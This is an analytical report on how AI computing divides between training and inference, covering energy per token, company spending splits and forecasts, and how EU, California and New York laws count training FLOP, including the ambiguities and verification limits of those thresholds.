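Figures for energy per prompt go out of date quickly. Google reports that its median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, a 33-fold fall in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. Improvements to the models account for a factor of 23 and better use of machines for a factor of 1.4. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt, but did not explain which equipment this included. His figure is also not directly comparable with Google's because it is an average rather than a median.

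### One day of DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek published more useful data for comparing training with inference. In early 2025, it released figures for 24 hours of serving DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size and design. The service ran on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. It had already processed 342 billion of the input tokens in earlier requests and could load their KV cache from disk, which left 266 billion to compute. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

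Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each eight-GPU server averaged 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached tokens, and 14,800 output tokens per second. An average of 226.75 servers were in use, with a peak of 278.

DeepSeek ran prefill (processing input) and decode (generating output) on separate servers, so each speed applies to only one group. The daily totals confirm this. Processing 608 billion input tokens a day at 73,700 per second per server takes about 95 servers, and generating 168 billion output tokens at 14,800 per second per server takes about 131. The total of about 227 matches the reported average.

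### Energy per token in training and serving

DeepSeek-V3 is a rare case in which both the GPU-hours and the number of GPUs are public. DeepSeek reports that pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million GPU-hours. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* states that the company used 2,048 H800s, so pretraining would have lasted about 54 days.

If each GPU drew 700 watts, the energy per token is

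training: 2.66 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 700 watts ÷ 14.8 × 10¹² tokens = 0.45 joules

decode: 8 GPUs × 700 watts ÷ 14,800 tokens per second = 0.38 joules

The table adds prefill, with all the prefill servers' energy assigned to the 266 billion tokens they had to compute. Operation counts follow the 6N and 2N rules, where N is the model's 37 billion active parameters. The energy column includes only the GPUs' energy.

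| Work | Tokens per second per server | FLOP per token | Share of peak FP8 speed | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12,400 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 17% | 0.45 |
| Prefill | 32,200 | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 15% | 0.17 |
| Decode | 14,800 | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 7% | 0.38 |

Prefill does a third as many operations as training and uses 38% as much energy, roughly in proportion. Decode also does a third as many operations as training but uses 83% as much energy. The arithmetic units work at a similar rate in training and prefill but less than half as fast in decode, because the chips spend more of their time reading weights and caches and exchanging results with other servers.

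DeepSeek had already done a lot to make decode efficient. Each decode server handled around 700 requests at a time, at about 21 tokens per second per user. The company also spread the model's experts over many servers so that each expert could process tokens from all of them.

Evidence from a slower chip supports this explanation. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on a server with eight H20s. An H20 has about 15% of the H800's FP8 speed, yet the server produced 39% as many tokens as one of DeepSeek's. If arithmetic speed had limited DeepSeek's servers, the H20 server should have produced only about 15% as many. The prompts and software differed, so the comparison is only rough.

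The most important assumption in this comparison is that GPUs draw 700 watts in both training and decode. They probably draw less in decode, because their arithmetic units are less busy. If training GPUs drew the full 700 watts, decode GPUs would have to average only about 280 watts for the energy per token to fall to a third of the training figure. GPUs drew that little in some bench tests, but those tests used small models and small batches.

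The training figure leaves out experiments and later training stages. Neither figure includes CPUs, network equipment or cooling. If DeepSeek's training servers drew as much power as the one at Brookhaven, the training figure would be 0.64 joules for the whole server.

Other operators of the same model would get different decode results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source system that produced 22,300 output tokens per second on each eight-GPU H100 server, or 0.25 joules per token at rated GPU power. The test used 2,000-token prompts and did not include the spare capacity that a public service needs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports a further 2.7-fold increase in decoding throughput on newer GPUs.

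Faster answers take more energy per token. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, the best throughput was 1,376 tokens per second per GPU, but it fell to 74 when each user had to receive 50 tokens per second. If the GPUs drew the same power in both cases, each token would take more than 18 times as much energy at the faster speed. Decode is therefore close to training in energy per token only when the operator accepts fairly slow answers.

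Counting operations would also overestimate how long serving takes to overtake training. DeepSeek's service computed about 434 billion tokens a day, counting new input and output. At that rate, the service would take 102 days to perform as many operations as the pretraining run, but only 61 days to use as many GPU-hours, because decode performs fewer operations per GPU-hour.

### The load over a day

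Demand for a chat service follows its users' waking hours. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers over day and night, 82% of its peak of 278. At 700 watts per GPU, the difference between average and peak is about 0.3 megawatts.

The site's total power doesn't have to follow this cycle. According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when fewer people used the service. A meter at such a site might show a nearly constant load while the work changed from mostly inference to a mix of inference, research and training. Google instead keeps spare machines ready for sudden demand.

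From second to second, power draw varies much less in serving than in training. Requests arrive at different times, so some are in prefill, which draws more power, while others are in decode. Across thousands of servers, these differences mostly cancel out. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create the repeated facility-wide fluctuations that training does.

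POLCA (2023), an earlier fleet study by Microsoft, examined the power use of language models in the company's Azure cloud to help plan its power supply. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that POLCA found systematic differences between training and inference. The 2026 paper's own classifier uses readings from individual chips.

Development work draws power less regularly than a large training run or a public service. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that in two clusters used to develop language models, about 30% of GPUs were idle and drew 60 watts each, while others exceeded their 400-watt rating. A site running many small experiments could therefore do a lot of training without showing a strong, regular pattern in its total power draw.

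### What site power can reveal

An inspector who knows or assumes which chips a site uses can calculate an upper limit on its computing from its power. If they ran at the B200's BF16 speed and 40% utilisation, the 83,000 GPUs at Meta's 150-megawatt site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 15 days. A 1.5-megawatt site with the same chips would need over four years. A regulator could therefore use a power cutoff to find sites large enough for such runs, but would have to revise it as chips became more efficient. Even a large site, though, could use all its power for serving models rather than training them.

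An inspector looking for training would need much faster readings than ordinary meters provide. Utilities usually compare planned with actual power over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, long enough for more than a hundred training updates. Detecting a 3-hertz cycle takes more than six readings per second. Meta's rack sensors average power over one second and record it every few seconds, and the company found its monitoring too slow to trigger smoothing at the right moments. Grid sensors such as Dominion's are fast enough, but readings taken some distance away can mix several sites together.

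A strong, regular swing in power draw at about 0.1 to 3 hertz would be good evidence that many GPUs were working in step, usually because of training. Inspectors would still need to interpret the frequency and timing carefully, because other equipment can cause oscillations. Dominion also recorded one of 14.7 to 14.8 hertz from an area with many data centres. It lasted about two hours, and the facility's owner traced it to backup power equipment.

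The lack of a swing is much weaker evidence of what a site is doing. An operator could remove the swing with software that slows training by a few per cent, hide it with batteries, or split the site among several jobs with different timing. The servers that generate answers for reinforcement-learning training would also look much like a chat service in power records.

Utilities increasingly need data center operators to smooth their power draw, and a regulator could hardly treat a flat load as suspicious when the local grid operator had demanded it. If batteries did the smoothing, sensors between the batteries and the GPUs would still detect the swings. But an operator could instead smooth the load by running extra calculations, which would keep even the GPUs' own power draw level, and an inspector would then need records of what the chips were computing.

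## Estimates of how computing divides between training and inference

A power meter measures how much electricity a site uses, but seldom shows how much goes to training. Estimates of the split therefore come mostly from company accounts, press reports and forecasts. The estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things.

Suppose a developer's chips spend 50% of their time serving customers, 5% on final training runs and 45% on other research. Suppose also that a third of the other research consists of running models without changing their weights, for example to test them or to generate data. The developer's training share could then be any of these:

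| What counts as training | Share of chip time |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 5% |
| All work that updates weights | 35% |
| Everything except serving customers | 50% |

The 5% and the 50% are close to estimates for OpenAI. The one third is only an assumption.

### Research and serving at four companies

OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research, which here includes all training, took a larger share in 2024. Epoch bases this on reported figures and gives no percentages.

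Spending figures allow a rough check. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research computing at about $5 billion in 2024. That would be about 74% of the company's reported cloud spending that year, which was $6.8 billion according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The same source gives reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion for 2025. The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs that year at $8.4 billion, which would leave 48% for research.

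Epoch AI also compiled spending for Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion | 48% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
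| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from the documents they published when listing their shares. Z.ai's research share was high because it had few customers, with revenue of only $27 million in the half-year.

Anthropic's figures are less certain because they rest on press reports from December 2025. The company reportedly expected $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40%, meaning 40% of revenue would remain after paying the cost of serving customers. Epoch counted the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as spending on inference computing. It calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

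OpenAI's accounts point to a different split. *OpenAI, adding it up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites audited figures showing that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and $6.05 billion for the cost of revenue in 2025, which puts research at 64% of the two combined. These figures do not directly measure how the chips were used, because accountants sort costs by business purpose and the payments may cover more than computing.

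The two American companies also count inference computing differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Anthropic pays for that computing. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Epoch estimates that this computing might have been up to a quarter as much as that of OpenAI's whole fleet. Including it would raise inference from half of OpenAI's 2025 computing to as much as 60%.

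### The cost of final training runs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The estimates count pretraining and later stages such as reinforcement learning, but only for released models. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research spending from the listing documents. They estimated the cost of each released model by converting its training FLOP into GPU-hours and multiplying by a rental price. For most models they used the BF16 speed of NVIDIA's H800, with utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Across the full ranges of utilisation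 and price, the same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain values to see how far the totals could vary. They also matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's computing months before its release.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Training it could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and the median estimate of $18 million is about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the research total still includes work on them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its accounts separate out the computing it rented for research but not the cost of its own hardware.

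If a company can learn from the leaders which methods work, it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether it holds. They also note that a follower that avoids the leader's experiments could reproduce a model for a fraction of its full development cost. A regulator that knew only a company's research budget could therefore misjudge what models the company could train.

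### What the 2026 figures add

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's computing costs for the first half of the year, and Sacra reports a further $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Sacra notes that this expense includes more than the cost of serving customers.

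These totals show that the 2025 split cannot carry over unchanged. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. At 2025's gross margin of 40%, serving those customers would have cost $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic's entire computing expense for the quarter. The same is true of the second quarter, when serving customers at that margin would have cost $7.0 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion and computing expense of $5.6 billion for that quarter.

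Anthropic must therefore have earned a higher margin in 2026, but the estimated split depends heavily on how much higher. If serving costs consisted entirely of computing, serving would account for 69% of the computing expense at a 60% margin in the third quarter, and 34% at an 80% margin.

Strauss and O'Reilly criticise the filing for leaving out how many tokens Anthropic's models processed and what each token cost. They want US regulators to require AI companies to report these figures, using a common definition of a token, much as oil producers have to report the volume and average cost of what they extract. Outsiders could then directly estimate the cost of serving the models.

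For OpenAI, the figures suggest that research could regain a larger share of computing spending. Epoch reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Sacra reports projected inference costs of $14.1 billion, or 28% of that amount. The two figures may not cover the same costs, and actual use could exceed the projection. Still, inference's share grows only if customer demand grows faster than a developer's spending on research, and OpenAI planned to increase both.

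### Money, chip time, operations and energy

A company's share of spending can differ from its share of chips. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Yet OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of the year, 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and capacity that arrived late in the year. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

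Prices can also change within a year. Anthropic's computing costs rose 77% in the third quarter of 2026, but $5 billion of the total was for short-term capacity priced well above its long-term rates, so the amount of computing probably grew by less. Anthropic is also starting to lease equipment directly and spread the cost over several years, so its expenses will track its chip use less closely.

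Chip time does not convert directly into operations either. DeepSeek's pretraining used about 17% of its chips' peak FP8 speed, by the earlier calculation, while its serving used about 10%, averaged over prefill and decode. If a company with those rates divided its chip time evenly between training and inference, training would perform 62% of the operations. Energy use would divide more evenly, because chips draw static power regardless of how many operations they perform. A treaty that limited training to half of a country's computing would have to specify whether the limit applied to chip time, operations, or energy.

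The same problem affects the share of final runs. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs take 10% of research spending at 40% utilisation, and the rest of the research averages 20% utilisation, final runs perform about 18% of the operations.

The type of chip a company rents also does not determine how the company will use it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that lets Anthropic assign its workloads among chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD.

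### Inference inside training

Company accounts would normally treat all of reinforcement learning as research, including the part in which the chips run inference.

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, including the share of reinforcement learning computing that goes to generation. The 2N and 6N rules give a starting point for estimating that share. Generation takes 2N operations per token and an update takes 6N, so if the software uses every generated token for one update, generation accounts for 25% of the operations.

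Its share of chip time is larger. The table applies the speeds of DeepSeek's servers, 14,800 tokens per second in decode and 12,400 in pretraining, to reinforcement learning. It leaves out prompts, scoring and waiting, but includes the effects of discarding answers that teach the model little, as some methods do, and of long answers slowing decode down.

| Case | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip time |
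|---|---|---|
| Every answer used once | 25% | 46% |
| Half the answers discarded | 40% | 63% |
| Half discarded, decode at half speed | 40% | 77% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and a real system could fall outside the range. Denain and Wu's assumptions support a similar conclusion. They describe reinforcement learning as heavy in inference and assume that it reaches 5 to 20% utilisation, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining. Their appendix uses a lower range, 1 to 10%. If a reinforcement-learning job averaged 10% utilisation and its updates ran at 25%, generation and waiting would together take 70% of the time.

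Synthetic data is also hard to classify as training or inference. A developer may have a finished model write millions of worked solutions and then train a new model on them. Generating the solutions is inference by any technical definition, but its only purpose is training. It may also take place months before the new model is trained, and at another site.

Sometimes another company does the inference. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own models on the answers. In Anthropic's records, this would look like serving a customer. A count of MiniMax's own computing would leave it out, unless a legal definition of training included data that other companies' models generated.

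### Forecasts for the whole industry

The consulting firm McKinsey predicts that inference will overtake training by 2030. McKinsey's *The future AI workload*, based on a December 2025 article, gives the following figures for worldwide data-centre demand in gigawatts:

| | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | 23.1 | 62.2 | 22% |
| AI inference | 20.9 | 93.3 | 35% |
| Inference as a share of AI demand | 47.5% | 60% | – |

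In McKinsey's figures, training was only slightly ahead of inference in 2025. If demand for each grows at a constant rate, inference overtakes training around the end of 2026. McKinsey's "by 2030" refers to the end of its forecast period.

McKinsey's forecast covers far more than the leading developers. Epoch's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. NVIDIA alone had sold the equivalent of over 13 million by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* concludes that most AI computing probably takes place outside the leading developers. The rest includes chips that run advertising systems and chips that many smaller customers rent from cloud companies. An even split at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole, even though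 McKinsey's estimate for 2025 is also close to even.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is the main official source on data-centre electricity, but the summary of its 2026 report on AI and energy does not divide consumption between training and inference. It describes several trends that could increase inference's share. Major model providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, and reasoning, agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text reply.

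The energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that if every conventional internet search were a simple AI text query, the total would be under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. Total inference energy depends mainly on heavier requests. If 1% of requests each used 1,000 times the energy of a simple one, the average request would use about 11 times as much as a simple one. The IEA says no comprehensive statistics exist on how often and how intensively people use AI, so its published totals are compatible with a decisive shift to inference but do not establish one.

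Different units also make the estimates harder to compare. The IEA reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, while McKinsey puts demand at 82 gigawatts. Much of the gap could be capacity that operators built but did not fully use. If one kind of site runs closer to full load than another, its share of energy will be larger than its share of gigawatts.

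Growth in the number of tokens is also a poor guide to inference's share of computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Operators could therefore serve far more agents without giving inference a larger share of their chips.

### Energy per message, with development included

Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours per chatbot message includes some of the energy used for development, but the guide does not give the amount. If serving took 0.24 watt-hours, as Google measured for its median prompt, development would account for the other 0.36, or 60%. Research also made up 60% of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025. This makes the estimate plausible, but Ostrovsky may have calculated it differently.

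The result depends greatly on how much development work the estimate includes. The next table starts from Google's 0.24 watt-hours and adds energy for development in proportion to spending at different companies. It assumes that a dollar of research and a dollar of serving use the same amount of energy.

| Development included | Energy per message |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 Wh |
| Final runs only, at 10% of research, with research equal to serving | 0.26 Wh |
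| All research, with research equal to serving | 0.48 Wh |
| All research, in Anthropic's 2025 proportions | 0.60 Wh |
| All research, in Z.ai's 2025 proportions | 5.1 Wh |

A company with few users divides the energy used for its research among few messages, so its energy per message starts high and falls as it gains customers. Z.ai's high figure would therefore not mean that its models were inefficient.

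The estimate also depends on timing, because much of this year's research goes into models that people will use next year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that computing spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Dividing this year's research by this year's messages therefore attributes research on much larger future models to current users. If the same research were divided among three times as many messages, the 0.36 watt-hours would fall to 0.12.

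The figure of 0.6 watt-hours per message also does not describe the average use of AI. At full load, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity would supply 45.6 gigawatt-hours a day, enough for 76 billion messages at 0.6 watt-hours each, or 76 a day for each of its about one billion users. Most users probably send far fewer, so a large share of the capacity must go to heavier requests and research, or stand idle.

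## Laws that count the operations used in training

A law needs one definition of training that every developer can apply, even though companies and analysts may each use their own. The main laws on advanced AI models count the total operations that went into a model, with thresholds of 10²⁵ in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Ostrovsky's estimate for a recent frontier model, around 10²⁶ FLOP, is about ten times the European threshold but so close to the American ones that whether the model exceeds them can depend on how operations are counted.

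### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act but did not change this number. *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of 27 July 2026) still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and requires the Commission to change it when technology makes that necessary. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic'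 AI model threshold* (2025). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

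The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers, as a general rule, to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This covers every stage that updates the weights. It also covers the forward passes that generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

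Providers can leave out:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests
- experiments that contribute only through what the staff learned from them, including failed attempts to generate data
- the training of reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate
- the recomputation of activations to save memory

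A provider has to estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it has to keep monitoring the total, because later development of the same model adds to it. The provider reports the total to two significant figures in the notification, although the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%.

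According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that cannot find out the original total can instead use a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk.

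### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which the law defines as broad, adaptable models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original combined the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a requirement that computing costs exceed $100 million. The amended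 text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost requirement and uses California's counting rule almost word for word.

| | EU Act and guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Integer operations | the Act names only floating-point operations | yes |
| Fine-tuning | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | not named, but within the general rule | yes |
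| Synthetic-data generation | yes, unless the data are public | not mentioned |
| Failed runs | no, if only the staff's knowledge benefits | not mentioned |
| Adjustment for number format | none, stated explicitly | none |

The difference over integer operations matters little at present, because large training runs use floating-point numbers. The omissions in the two state laws matter more. "The original training run" could include generating its data or an abandoned first attempt, but neither law specifies this. Reinforcement learning most naturally includes both generating answers and updating the model.

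SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, treated fine-tuning differently. It would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier-model law.

The state laws may not last in their present form. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced it.

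### The same total in every number format

A FLOP total does not depend on how many bits each number has. Training the 70-billion-parameter example takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in either BF16 or FP4, but the time and energy differ between the two formats. The table assumes B200 GPUs at their rated 1,000 watts and 40% utilisation in BF16. The middle row uses the 20% speed-up reported for Dory1.0-4B, and the last row uses the full fourfold gain on the specification sheet.

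| Training run | FLOP | GPU-hours | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.94 million | 1,940 MWh |
| FP4, 20% faster | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.62 million | 1,620 MWh |
| FP4, four times as fast | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.49 million | 490 MWh |

Counting all operations equally, regardless of precision, makes sense for a rule about capability. In the NVFP4 experiments, 4-bit training raised the loss by around 1%, so an operation in FP4 contributes almost as much to a model as one in BF16. If a law multiplied operations by bit length, as TPP does for chips, a developer could perform four times as many operations in FP4 as in BF16 before reaching the threshold.

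The number format can still cause errors in the estimate. The Commission lets providers calculate the total from hardware records by multiplying chip-seconds, peak FLOP/s and utilisation. The peak speed and the utilisation must refer to the same format. The FP4 run in the middle row uses only 12% of the chips' FP4 peak. A provider that combined the FP4 peak with the customary 40% utilisation would report 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold, when the true total is well below it. The guidelines explain how to average over different types of chip but not over different formats on one chip, and "4-bit" training runs always mix formats.

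A legal limit on speed, unlike one on total operations, has to specify a number format. Executive Order 14110, a US order of October 2023, had limits of both kinds. It required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also describes a duty for cloud companies with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. Reaching that speed takes about 25,000 Rubin GPUs in BF16 but only 2,900 in FP4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

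### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. Of these, 5 trillion are synthetic, which the developer kept from 20 trillion generated by an older model with 400 billion active parameters. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates 15 trillion tokens, and the developer uses half of them for updates. The developer also abandoned an earlier pretraining run after 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it recomputes all activations during pretraining to save memory.

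| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 200 billion × 60 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 6 × 200 billion × 7.5 trillion | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning, generation | 2 × 200 billion × 15 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Abandoned run | assumed | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Recomputed activations | 2 × 200 billion × 60 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

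The total depends on which rows the law includes:

| Counting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| California and New York, only the stages they name | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
| EU, if all the synthetic data are public | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
| EU, if the synthetic data are private | 1.03 × 10²⁶ |
| California and New York, if synthetic data and the abandoned run also count | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |
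| Every operation the chips performed | 1.39 × 10²⁶ |

The EU presumption applies however the operations are counted. In California and New York, the developer could argue that it has not trained a frontier model, because the stages named in the law add up to less than 10²⁶. A regulator who read "training run" to include data preparation would conclude that it has. Because the EU allows a 30% margin, even a single reported total of 1.03 × 10²⁶ could mean an actual total anywhere from 7.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.34 × 10²⁶.

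The same thing can happen at the European threshold. If each stage used a tenth as many tokens, the total would be 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations if the synthetic data were public and 1.03 × 10²⁵ if it were private. The developer might escape the presumption by publishing the data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public material, but the exclusion does not make the model less capable.

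The guidelines do not limit the count to operations on the provider's own chips, so a developer that collects private answers from another company's model would apparently have to estimate the operations used to produce them. The estimate would require the model's number of active parameters, which the other company may keep secret. The count excludes the far larger number of operations used to train that model.

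### The case for a training threshold

Ansari gives three reasons why computing is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, so governments can detect them. Governments can also restrict access to advanced chips and measure computing in operations. The Commission adds that a FLOP total combines a model's size and the amount of training data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it calls the total "an imperfect proxy" for capability.

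The biggest advantage of counting operations is probably that a developer knows the approximate total before training begins, because it has to reserve chips for a large run in advance, whereas testing has to wait until the model exists. It is also hard to cross the threshold by accident. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 31 million B200-hours in BF16 at 40% utilisation, so nearly all small companies and university groups can ignore the law.

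The main weakness of these laws is verification. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. A finished model's weights do not record how many operations produced them. An inspector could compare the reported total with the chip-hours a cloud provider billed, but would still have to estimate utilisation and decide which jobs belonged to the model.

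Thresholds also become outdated. The computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, according to research that Ansari cites. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, which is the difference between the European and American thresholds. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who studied the European rule, recommend raising its threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it regularly.

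SB 53 requires a review every year. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These aims can conflict with an accurate count. Including the operations used to generate synthetic data and answers would make the total a better measure of what went into the model, but harder for outsiders to check, because that work looks like ordinary serving. The state may also go beyond transparency rules, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November.

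### The objection from inference

A model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and a program picks the best one. Neither method changes the model's weights or adds to the number of operations counted in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of rules for inference, argues that a training threshold therefore misses a growing share of what AI systems can do.

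The same study summarises earlier versions of the argument. Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute at inference, which is the only one that needs no additional training. Ansari suggests, as an illustration, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more inference.

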